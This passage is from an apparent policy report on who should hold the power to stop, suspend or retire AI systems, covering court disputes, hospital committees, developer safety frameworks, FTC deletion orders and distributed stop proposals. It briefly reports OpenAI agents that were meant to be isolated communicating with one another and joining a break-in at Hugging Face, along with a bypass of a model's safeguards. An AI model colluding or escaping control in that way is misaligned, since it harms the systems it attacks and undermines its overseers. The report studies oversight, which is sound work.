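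Both rulings can stand because they apply different statutes. The department can continue removing Claude and barring its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

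The order took effect immediately, but court review was slow. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. By the time it ruled, the original 180-day deadline for removing Claude had passed.

### Who should decide how the military uses a model?

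The department mainly argues that elected leaders and their appointees, not a company, should decide how the armed forces operate. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) stresses the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential military AI keeps control over lawful uses. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, the department said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

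Two incidents made this worry concrete. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use, and no evidence suggests that the company tried to stop it.

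Anthropic argues that it knows best where its models fail, and that it told the department about its limits openly. The department could accept them or buy from someone else. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. If refusing a contract term can lead to exclusion as a security risk, suppliers will be reluctant to state any limits.

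The department's argument is a very good reason not to buy Claude, and Judge Lin agreed that the department was free to choose another supplier. It is a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in defence work. The department tests every new version before approving it, and the record before Judge Lin contained no explanation of why those tests would miss a harmful change. The appeals court answered that examining every contractor's use of Claude would bring delay, expense and uncertainty. Better contract terms could have addressed much of the fear about future versions by guaranteeing notice of changes, continued use of an approved version, and help in moving to another supplier, which Amodei had repeatedly offered.

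### Who sits on a hospital's AI committee

A hospital that has obtained the right to suspend a tool must still decide which of its people may use that right. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance on this in September 2025. It recommends involving executives, clinical departments, specialists in compliance, information technology, cybersecurity and safety reporting, and people who can represent patients' needs. Committees vary in practice, with Michigan Medicine's representing nine departments and CommonSpirit's having 25 members.

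A committee may have clearer power to admit a tool than to remove one, as at Michigan. There seems to be no national count of how often committees stop a tool. Michigan's 2020 pause is one of the few documented cases, and it began with complaints from nurses, not a scheduled review. Many committees would lack the evidence to act. A 2025 study in *Health Affairs* by Paige Nong and colleagues found that 61 percent of US hospitals using predictive models had tested their accuracy on the hospital's own data, and 44 percent had tested them for bias. In the other 39 percent, a committee would have had no local accuracy figure to challenge the supplier's figure.

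### Separating the power to stop from the team that benefits

The people who chose a tool usually have the most to lose from stopping it. To stop a sepsis tool, a department head who had promised savings from it would have to admit that the savings were not coming. Even an honest manager in that position will tend to ask for one more month of data before deciding.

M-25-21 largely takes the opposite approach. It encourages federal agencies to let the officials responsible for a programme's results accept the risks of its AI. Those officials know how stopping the AI would harm the people they serve, but they may also be the people who asked for it. The memo does require a process for independent review before an agency accepts the risk, when a new tool has no track record.

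Giving the power to an outsider creates the reverse problem. A safety officer could easily stop tools too often, because the officer will be blamed if a faulty tool hurts someone but may hear nothing about patients whom a needlessly stopped tool would have saved.

A hospital could reduce both problems by having different people decide on short and long suspensions. A trained person on each shift, who does not report to the department that bought the tool, could suspend it for up to 72 hours. A committee that includes that department would decide on any longer suspension, and the tool would stay off until the committee had recorded its reasons for bringing it back. Giving the person on shift this power would meet the demand in Nextgov's commentary on federal AI that someone be able to halt a system without first going through legal, procurement, technical and managerial reviews. The committee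 would let the people who know what a suspension would disrupt argue against it, but they could not block it at the start.

### What frontier developers promise

The developers of frontier models have written their own rules about when they would stop or delay their work.

| Developer | Commitment | Who decides | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy of February 2026 | Delay development if the company leads the AI race and the risk of catastrophe is significant | Its own leaders | Its board, after consulting a trust |
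| OpenAI, framework of April 2025 | Halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards | Its leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind, framework of September 2025 | Release a model with certain dangerous capabilities only after a review finds the safeguards adequate | Internal governance bodies | Google |

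Under all three commitments, the companies themselves define the dangerous capabilities, run most of the tests and decide whether the results call for a stop. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

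Anthropic's earlier policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' capabilities, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 Anthropic removed that unilateral commitment, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

That is a serious argument, particularly if several rivals are only months behind, because a company that stopped alone might give up its influence without making the world any safer. But the change also weakened the promise where it was most likely to be tested. Outsiders could at least try to check whether Anthropic's safeguards were strong enough for its models. They have much less chance of checking its private judgement about which company is ahead, and a company that falls behind no longer has to delay.

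Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty. However, it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer can therefore still abandon a commitment, but it is harder to do so quietly.

### Boards, trusts and voluntary restrictions

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board. Its trustees hold no Anthropic stock, so they don't profit when a new model sells well. They can't order the company to turn off a model, but they can choose directors who could replace the chief executive. This power may influence the company over years, but it would be far too slow in an emergency. The company's owners can also amend the arrangement that gives the trust its power.

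OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the more direct power to halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, leads the committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. The committee can act on a danger that the company did not foresee when it set those thresholds, but it still depends on the company's staff to tell it what a model can do.

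Formal authority over a company may also fail when employees and financial interests oppose its use. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all employees threatened to leave, many with valuable shares at stake, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him then lost their seats. A board committee that halted a profitable model could face similar pressure.

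Developers sometimes limit their own work. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted internal work on its Astra model. A rule about public release would not have covered that work. A restriction is easier for a company to accept than a complete halt because some research can continue. But no law gave an outsider the power to extend OpenAI's restriction, so the company could decide by itself when to lift it.

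### Speed, knowledge and commercial pressure

Insiders can act within minutes, and they are often the only people who can repair the fault. Perez reports, for example, that after the June order against Anthropic, access returned once the company had trained a classifier to block the bypass that worried officials. No government agency could have made that repair without the company's help.

But developers are not always the first to notice a danger. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face detected and stopped them without knowing where they had come from. According to Perez, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had the best access to what the agents were doing, but it could not act on that information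 until someone checked it.

Knowing about a problem also doesn't guarantee that a developer will act on it. In 340 of the incidents that Perez studied, a stop was available and nobody used it. The figures can't show how many of those failures were due to money. But a company that delays a model loses sales and perhaps its lead, while most of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. Outside evaluators with access to the same logs could narrow the gap in knowledge, and their reports would make it harder for a developer to claim that it had seen no reason to stop.

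## Retiring a system for good

Most of the stops described so far left the system ready to restart. When an organisation retires a system, someone has to deal with everything that a suspension leaves in place.

### What remains after the switch is off

Suppose a hospital decides never to use its old sepsis model again. Copies may remain in backups and on test computers. The supplier may also have trained a newer model to reproduce the old one's scores, in which case a fault in the old model could carry over to the new one.

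Other parts of the hospital may depend on the scores, such as a program that decides which patients a rapid-response team visits first. Johnson and colleagues found that organisations could abandon stand-alone products such as chatbots much more easily than algorithms built into larger processes. When US courts ruled against programs that assessed people's eligibility for care, officials hurried to set up another process, for example by training human assessors. Individual users can depend on a system too. In August 2025 OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT when it launched a successor, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many users complained.

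A patient harmed by a missed alert may need the old model's scores and version history to prove it. Past decisions can also keep causing harm. If software wrongly cut someone's welfare benefits, that person may lose money every month until an official reopens the case, even after the software is retired.

### The power to order a model deleted

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete models as well as the data used to build them. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the legal term for giving up the gains from wrongdoing. According to Mintz (2024), the agency first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had improperly collected Facebook users' data.

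The best-known case concerns Everalbum, the developer of a photo app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company promised to leave face recognition off unless users turned it on, but turned it on automatically for almost everyone outside three US states and the European Union. It also kept photos it had promised to delete when users closed their accounts.

Under the settlement, which the FTC finalised in May 2021, Everalbum had to delete those photos and any model it had developed "in whole or in part" with its users' biometric data, even if it had trained the model mostly on lawful data. World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* quotes Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, saying the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". Deleting only the photos would have done Everalbum little harm, because its models had already learned from them.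 It had closed the Ever app in August 2020 but stayed in business as Paravision, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*.

In the Rite Aid case, the FTC combined deletion with a ban. It alleged that the pharmacy chain used facial recognition in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. False matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian communities.

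The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops or online for five years and gave it 45 days to delete the images and any models derived from them. Rite Aid had already stopped using the system, so the ban mainly kept it from installing a similar one from another supplier, which deletion alone would have allowed. The chain closed its last shops in October 2025, with more than three years of the ban left.

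### Legal basis and proof

The FTC Act doesn't mention deleting models. Section 5 prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, and the FTC can order a company to stop them. Against Rite Aid, the agency also relied on Section 13(b), which lets it ask a federal court for an injunction. Bloomberg Law's *AMG Holding Still Has FTC Scrambling as Footing Shifts* (2024) explains that in 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not let the FTC recover money. That ruling was about money, but a company could argue that losing a valuable model amounts to much the same thing. No court ruled on that argument in either case, because both companies settled and gave up their right to challenge the orders.

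This legal basis also limits the remedy to companies that have treated consumers unfairly or deceptively. If a developer obtained its training data lawfully and described its sepsis model honestly, the FTC would find it much harder to order the model's deletion, even if the model missed too many patients.

The FTC relies on a company's own word that it has deleted a model. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to delete its models and confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The agency could also demand records with ten days' notice, interview employees who agreed to talk, and have its staff pose as customers. Those powers help if somebody suspects a lie, but neither company had to let an independent expert search for surviving copies. The public could expect to see Everalbum's compliance report after a year, according to MediaPost's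 *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*.

Rite Aid also had to identify every third party that had received the images or models, tell each one to delete them, and send any replies to the FTC. Government bodies were exempt, so a police force could keep what it had received. Suppliers had not signed the settlement, so one that refused would have been defying a request from Rite Aid.

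### Deletion orders in 2025 and 2026

The FTC has recently become more reluctant to use such remedies. In December 2024 it banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a tool that generated customer reviews, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. A year later, under new leadership, it cancelled the order. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the agency thought its complaint had not established a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

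The Rytr order banned a service but did not require the company to delete a model. If an agency changes its mind, a company can restart a banned service, but it can't recover a model it has fully destroyed. Deletion is therefore more lasting than a ban, and much harder to correct if it was a mistake.

In March 2026 the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given user photos to the facial-recognition company Clarifai in 2014. The order bars OkCupid from misrepresenting how it handles personal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, but Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company certified to the FTC that it had deleted 3 million photos and told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models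 trained on them. Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models there were or how long it had used them.

Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reported that, on the day of the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said people see deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", but that all options were still open. One reason for caution is that deletion can hurt people who did nothing wrong. If 50 companies have built products on one model, destroying it may break all of those products. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a 2025 law article, considers these effects on third parties and calls for a wider range of remedies.

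Korea has also used this remedy. In January 2025, its privacy regulator ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that predicted whether customers would have enough money for their App Store purchases. Another company, Kakao Pay, had supplied its users' data without their consent. The regulator's announcement, PIPC (2025), describes destroying the model as a way to address the root cause. Edaily reported that in June 2026 a Seoul court rejected Kakao Pay's challenge to its own penalties, but the court did not rule on the order against Alipay.

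### Why organisations abandon systems

Deletion orders are rare, and most organisations that retire a system do so for other reasons. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) used experts and web searches to find 61 cases of automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Governments cancelled 31 of the systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot (as Amsterdam later did with Smart Check) and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums adopted in advance.

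| Factor in the decision | Number of the 61 systems |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| The agency was concerned about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
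| The supplier withdrew the system | 3 |

Many systems had several of these factors. "Legal action" also covers nine cases in which city councils passed bans, so only about ten involved lawsuits or formal complaints. Doubts about effectiveness were the most common factor, but an agency may find it easier to admit that a program didn't work than that it discriminated.

Of the 31 cancellations of systems already in use, 18 resulted from a government review or legal challenge. The researchers looked only at cancelled systems, so their figures can't show how often such reviews and challenges lead to cancellation.

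Johnson and colleagues included unsuccessful campaigns in their study. They found that companies dropped consumer products faster than organisations dropped systems used on people who might not know about them. Going to court took a lot of time and money. Lawyers for people whose home-care benefits Idaho had cut spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts before reaching a settlement.

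Some of the 24 successes in that study were partial, because the researchers counted a product as abandoned if even one customer dropped it. Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a program that predicted where crimes would happen, but dozens of other US cities had contracts for it. A month after losing Los Angeles, the company renamed itself Geolitica. Another police technology firm bought some of its intellectual property in 2023 and still maintains versions of the software.

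Most organisations in the study did not revisit the decisions their abandoned systems had made. Employers, for instance, did not reconsider rejected job applications. In 2020, however, Britain's exam boards withdrew algorithm-adjusted grades and used teachers' assessments instead. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care an algorithm had cut, but hundreds of others in a similar position got nothing. The law offers little guidance here. Perez found that none of the forty AI governance instruments in the 2026 survey fully sets out what an organisation must preserve after a stop.

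### SyRI and Robodebt

The Dutch government's welfare system SyRI (short for "system risk indication") combined records from several agencies to flag people for fraud investigations. Civil rights groups and others sued the state in 2018. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had kept the risk model secret, so the court could not check how it worked. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

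Australia's Robodebt scheme compared benefit records with annual tax data to find people who had supposedly been overpaid. It often spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what a person earned in each one. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits while out of work would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. The government then demanded repayment unless the person could prove the calculation wrong.

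In 2017 a tribunal member ruled that debts calculated this way had no legal basis. The government neither appealed nor changed the system, so the ruling helped only the person who had brought the case. In November 2019 the government was facing a Federal Court test case brought by Deanna Amato, who had received one of these demands. That month it stopped relying on averaged income alone and, days later, conceded that her debt was invalid.

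| | SyRI | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| In use | 2014–2020 | 2016–2019 |
| Who ended it | A court | The government, during a test case |
| What the court's decision covered | The system's whole legal basis | One woman's debt |
| Earlier cases | The court ordered no general review | The government refunded hundreds of thousands of people |

The Dutch ruling was much broader, but the Australians got more redress, largely because of the records each system left. SyRI produced risk reports that officials had no duty to tell people about, so someone under investigation might never learn that SyRI was the reason. Robodebt sent people bills, which recorded how much the government had demanded and gave lawyers the basis for a class action.

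The Australian government had unlawfully collected about A$751 million from 381,000 people. It began refunds in 2020 and agreed to pay a further A$112 million to settle the class action. In 2023 a public inquiry found that officials had received warnings about the scheme's legality before it began. In September 2025, almost six years after it stopped the averaging, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

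Johnson and colleagues mention Dutch payments of €30,000 to families falsely accused of fraud. Those payments came from a separate scandal over childcare benefits, so they did not compensate people for SyRI. The ruling left the government free to try again with a better law. In 2024 the Dutch Senate passed an act on data sharing between agencies that critics call "Super SyRI".

### The steps of an orderly retirement

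A workable procedure would assign each step to someone who knows enough to certify it and, where possible, has little to gain from certifying it falsely.

| Step | What has to happen | Who should certify it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Record the reasons, the date, and the versions and uses covered | The hospital board, agency head, regulator or court that ordered the retirement |
| Notice | Tell users, other customers and the people whose cases the system affected | The sector's regulator |
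| Replacement | Test another way of doing the work and train staff to use it | The head of the service that relied on the system, such as a chief nurse |
| Preservation of evidence | Copy the model, its logs and its past decisions | An independent custodian, such as a public auditor |
| Deletion or sealed storage | Remove working copies and any derived models the decision covers | A senior officer of each company holding copies, under oath |
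| Verification | Search for surviving copies and connections | A technical auditor whom the regulator chooses |
| Redress | Find, reopen and correct harmful decisions | An ombudsman or court |

If the system is dangerous, its operator should suspend it first and work through these steps while it is off. Otherwise, the operator should have the replacement ready before switching the system off. NIST suggests that organisations involve affected people when assessing the impact of decommissioning a model. Patients and nurses might point out, for example, that the night shift relies on alerts that the day shift ignores.

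Records that may still be needed have to be preserved before a system is deleted. If Australia had wiped its Robodebt records on the day it stopped the scheme, it could not have worked out whom to repay. The Everalbum order sensibly let the company keep material that the law required it to preserve as evidence, provided it told the FTC what it was keeping and why. The company had to delete the material within 30 days after that duty ended.

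Sealed storage is the better choice when people may still need to study a model or challenge its decisions. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This would help researchers investigate an old model's behaviour, but the weights could be stolen. Deletion is better when the company had no right to the training data, or when the danger of theft outweighs the model's remaining value as evidence.

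An auditor can't prove that no copy of a retired model exists, but can check backups and access logs and find out whether any customer's software still receives scores from it. If a successor makes the same unusual mistakes, the auditor should ask how the company trained it.

To begin redress, the operator could review a random sample of the system's past decisions. Suppose a retired program cut benefits in 10,000 cases, and reviewers find mistakes in 60 of 300 cases chosen at random. The true error rate is then probably between 15 and 25 percent, which means about 1,500 to 2,500 people wrongly lost money. That many errors would amply justify reviewing every case without waiting for people to apply, since many may not know that a program made the decision.

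## Arguments over who should hold each power

An orderly retirement leaves time to give each step to a different person, but an emergency doesn't. Who holds the power to stop an AI system when trouble starts therefore matters a great deal, and every candidate for that role has a serious weakness.

### Six tests for a holder

Arguments for a particular holder usually appeal to at least one of six tests:

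- knowledge of the system and of the place where people use it;
- independence from anyone who profits from keeping it running;
- speed;
- legitimacy, meaning that the people who bear the consequences have good reason to accept the holder's authority;
- ability to carry out the stop, or to make someone else do so;
- answerability for a wrongful stop.

Knowledge and independence are the qualifications that conflict most often. The people who understand a model best usually work for the company that sells it, and those who know how a tool behaves on a ward usually work for the hospital that bought it. An outsider can learn from them but may come to depend on their goodwill.

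A regulator that can stop a system quickly is harder to hold to account. Requiring a hearing first protects the company from mistakes but leaves the system running until the hearing ends. A law could instead allow immediate stops and make the regulator compensate companies for wrongful ones. But a regulator with a budget of $50 million would be very reluctant to suspend a model whose owner could claim $1 billion, while a regulator that never pays compensation has less reason to check its evidence. Written reasons and prompt review are a reasonable compromise, because they expose bad decisions without ruining the agency that made them.

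| Possible holder | Best at | Worst at |
|---|---|---|
| Central AI agency | Technical knowledge and speed | Knowing each workplace; resisting political pressure |
| Sector regulator | Knowing how people use the system | Dangers common to every use |
| Court | Independence and answerability | Speed and technical knowledge |
| Developer | Carrying out the stop | Independence |
| Licensed verification organisation | Technical knowledge | Independence, if developers pay it; legitimacy |
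| Affected people | Legitimacy and first-hand knowledge of harm | Carrying out the stop |

### A central agency or the existing regulators

Amodei argued for a central agency in June 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes his proposal, which would model AI regulation on agencies like the FAA and give the regulator the power to block or reverse a release. Outside testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three.

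These dangers come from the model itself, so without a central agency, each sector's regulator would need the same scarce specialists to find them. A central agency would also make clear who has to act. Perez points out that Executive Order 14409 gives AI security tasks to five officials without naming a lead, and that none of the five was involved when the government stopped Anthropic's models that month.

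The main objection is that nobody understands every field in which people use AI. The California Chamber of Commerce raised it against a more modest body, the seven-member commission that would write California's audit standards, arguing that no seven people could have enough expertise in health care, finance, transport and every other field. A large agency could hire more specialists, but whoever controlled it would have power over every AI company. The government's unpublished release framework gives some idea of the risk. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders don't even know which models it covers.

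Taylor Owen, who studies technology policy at McGill University, expects several, more specialised bodies instead. Owen told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that consumer harms from AI differ fundamentally from risks to health care or finance, which already have regulators. A health regulator knows what doctors would do without a sepsis alert, so it can judge the harm from switching the alert off as well as the harm from leaving it on.

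But when many bodies share a power, each may wait for another to use it. For this reason, Perez doubts that Korea's emergency-stop power, which is spread across many bodies, could work in a real emergency. The two positions can be reconciled if sector regulators control particular uses, a central agency deals with dangers that remain however a system is used, and the law specifies who leads when a case involves both.

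### Courts, and developers under a statutory process

The argument for giving courts the power is that a judge doesn't sell the model or work for the president, and must hear both sides and give reasons. The Dutch court that ended SyRI had all these advantages over the ministry that ran it. The main objection, made by Fidler (2020) in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here’s How They’re Doing*, is that courts act too late and on too narrow a question. Federal courts took more than ten years to rule consistently that police need a warrant to use Stingrays, which track mobile phones, and by then the devices were widespread.

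Anthropic has proposed a way for the courts to act faster. A draft bill it circulated to lawmakers in October 2026 would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) explains that the threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would request a suspension, and a federal judge in Washington would decide whether to grant it. No other department or official could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

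Below that threshold, the developer would keep every decision. This is the strongest case for leaving power with developers, because they would keep their advantages in speed and repair, and a statutory process would protect them from another unexplained order like the one in June. The objection is that a company subject to the rules wrote them and set the threshold high.

Two events in 2026 suggest how high the threshold is. The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would almost certainly have fallen below it if, as Anthropic says, the bypass exposed only a few minor flaws. The break-in at Hugging Face involved agents escaping their developer's control, but nobody has publicly shown that it threatened 50 people or $1 billion. The process could also be slow when a disaster is imminent. An outside evaluator who found such a danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then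 have to persuade a judge.

The Senate's September draft reversed the order. According to Stan, the government could have blocked a model's release first, and the company could then have challenged the decision in federal court. While the judge considers the case, the public bears the risk under Anthropic's bill, whereas the company bears the loss under the Senate draft. A statute could divide the burden by letting an agency order a stop for a few days and requiring a judge's approval to extend it.

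### Licensed verification organisations

Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813, and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, both support licensed verification organisations. The Alliance for Secure AI argues that technical rules in a statute may be obsolete before they take effect, whereas a commission can keep its standards current. Perez cites the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's proposal for a stronger form of private oversight, which would require companies to hire a licensed private regulator and have the government oversee those regulators' results.

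TechNet, a technology trade association, objects that a company could face conflicting standards because California, Ohio and Connecticut are developing different schemes. Congress could solve that problem. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national rules for independent audits of the largest developers.

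A harder problem is that a developer may be able to choose who verifies its model. Connecticut plans a pilot from 2027 to 2030 with up to five verification organisations. If each of five had an 80 percent chance of catching a certain flaw, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would miss it would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. A developer that could try all five and publish only the best result would probably get a clean report on a model with that flaw.

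Random assignment could make AI verifiers more honest. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, economists had pollution auditors assigned to factories at random, paid from a central fund and checked by a second team. These auditors were far less likely to report false compliance than auditors chosen by the factories, and the factories went on to pollute less. But the same arrangement would not give AI verifiers the public authority to order a stop. In Connecticut, according to Perez, a verifier's evidence will count only in certain private lawsuits, and verifiers can't demand access to a company that stays out of the scheme.

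### City votes on police surveillance

People whom an AI system may harm rarely have any control over it, but some US cities have laws that let elected representatives refuse surveillance tools before the police buy them. These laws cover number-plate readers, facial recognition and predictive policing, as well as simpler equipment such as cameras. EFF, a digital rights group, supports the laws because they let communities say "no" outright.

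Fidler examined 14 such laws in 2020. All but one let the city council or another civilian body reject a purchase, and eight allowed residents some limited right to sue. Seven places were actively overseeing their police and four were not. The remaining laws were too new to judge, or there was too little public evidence. Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis had gone furthest, approving tools or policies and making the police revise their rules for using them. Fidler does not say how many purchases were refused.

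More than 20 places now have such laws. In *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*, Southerland found "scant evidence" that the laws had been central to stopping police technologies, apart from outright bans such as San Francisco's 2019 ban on the use of facial recognition by city departments. Refusals may be rare because police no longer request tools they expect to be denied, or because councils approve nearly everything. Critics quoted by Southerland fear that a tool becomes harder to challenge once a council has approved it.

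New York City's law requires the police only to report their tools. In 2021 the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project called it the weakest of these laws and found minimal compliance. That year a public outcry, rather than the law, led the city's police to give up Digidog, a robot dog with cameras and AI. The department acquired robot dogs again in 2023.

Some residents want more police surveillance. According to Lawfare, a dozen people attended a hearing in Hartford, Connecticut, to oppose a proposed surveillance law and ask for more police cameras. A council that approves a surveillance system may therefore be representing its voters, while the people the police are most likely to stop are outvoted.

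### German works councils

German employees have a stronger power over technology through the works councils they elect to represent them within a company. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs its works council's agreement to introduce or use equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts apply this to any equipment capable of such monitoring, including a lot of ordinary office software.

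If the employer and the works council can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Each side appoints the same number of members, and a neutral person chairs. The works council can therefore keep a system off until the board rules, but not indefinitely. If the employer goes ahead anyway, the works council can ask a labour court to stop it. Since 2021, it has also been easier for a works council that has to assess an AI system to bring in an expert at the employer's expense.

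German works councils' power to veto workplace monitoring has had some effect in court. A conciliation board had decided to let an insurer constantly record how its claims staff worked, and the employees needed a further appeal to stop it. The Federal Labour Court struck down the board's decision in 2017. But in January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT through private accounts. The court found that there was no monitoring for the works council to veto, because the employer could not see what staff typed.

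Nobody appears to have counted how many systems works councils have blocked. Court cases would be a poor guide, since many disputes end in an agreement on which data the employer may collect. Fewer than half of private-sector employees have a works council. The power is meant to protect workers, so nurses at a German hospital could not use it to veto a sepsis tool because it missed too many patients. If the tool recorded how quickly each nurse answered an alert, they could veto the recording and use that power to bargain for better alerts.

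Amsterdam's Participatieraad could only advise against the city's welfare program. A works council has much more power, because its objection keeps the system off. A neutral chair can break a deadlock, and an expert can explain the technology. Cities could give welfare recipients the same power to object, along with a neutral chair and an expert, without giving them a permanent veto.

### Perez's proposal to spread the duty to stop

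For AI agents, finding one suitable holder may not be enough, because several companies control parts of the same system. Perez identifies six places where someone can interrupt an agent:

- the model;
- the agent's connections to tools and services;
- the server running the agent's program;
- the servers running the model;
- the chips;
- the power supply.

Under Perez's proposal, whoever controls each part of an AI system would have to keep the ability to stop it, and stop it when ordered. In an emergency, a public agency could issue orders with an expiry date, telling the operators of data centres, model hosts and the gateways between an agent and its tools to interrupt a specific activity. A plan agreed before the system went into use would bind all the companies. They would also need a way to check that an order was genuine, since an attacker could use a fake one to shut down a hospital's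 software.

Perez would also give deployers more influence over regulators. If a deployer produced credible evidence that a system had met a condition for stopping it, the regulator would have to evaluate the system and decide by a deadline, giving its reasons. A hospital's evidence could then protect patients in other hospitals as well as its own.

Coordination is the hardest part. When the Conficker computer worm spread in 2008, security firms, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A binding order would force companies to act, at least within one country, but they could still fail by accident. If a stop needed all six parts and each had an independent 95 percent chance of stopping within an hour, the stop would succeed 74 percent of the time. If each part's chance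 rose to 99 percent, the stop would succeed 94 percent of the time. Companies would therefore need to rehearse the plan together.

The proposal carries less risk of too many vetoes than it may seem to, because a data centre that must obey stop orders gains no new right to switch off a customer it dislikes. The risk comes from letting several authorities issue orders. If five governments could each stop a safe system, and each did so by mistake once in 25 years, the system would be stopped by mistake about once every five years. If all five then had to agree before it could restart, it would stay off until the slowest agreed. Putting expiry dates on stop orders helps, because the system can then restart if an authority does nothing.

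Perez assigns the emergency power to the agency "charged with oversight of the system", but no US agency has that job for general-purpose agents. The proposal divides up the work of stopping a system but does not settle whether a central agency or sector regulators should hold the power, so Congress would still have to name the body that gives the order.

### Should four bodies do four jobs?

Someone has to set the metrics, test the system, order it stopped and allow its return. SB 813 would separate the first two jobs, making it harder for a standard-setter to overlook flaws in its own test. Stan reports that Senate negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and that Senator Amy Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models.

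The case for separating testing from stopping is weaker. Employees may speak more freely to a tester who can't shut down their product, but a company can ignore a tester who has no power. Requiring the authority that can stop the product to respond to each failed test within a fixed time would keep that candour and make the result harder to ignore.

An official who ordered a mistaken stop may delay a system's return to avoid admitting the error, and one who approved the system may hurry its return. The FAA, for example, approved the 737 MAX, grounded it and decided when it could fly again. A separate body would have neither motive, but it would be blamed if a system failed after its return, and blamed little or not at all if a useful system stayed off too long. It should therefore have a deadline for its decision and be required to consider the harm done by keeping the system off.

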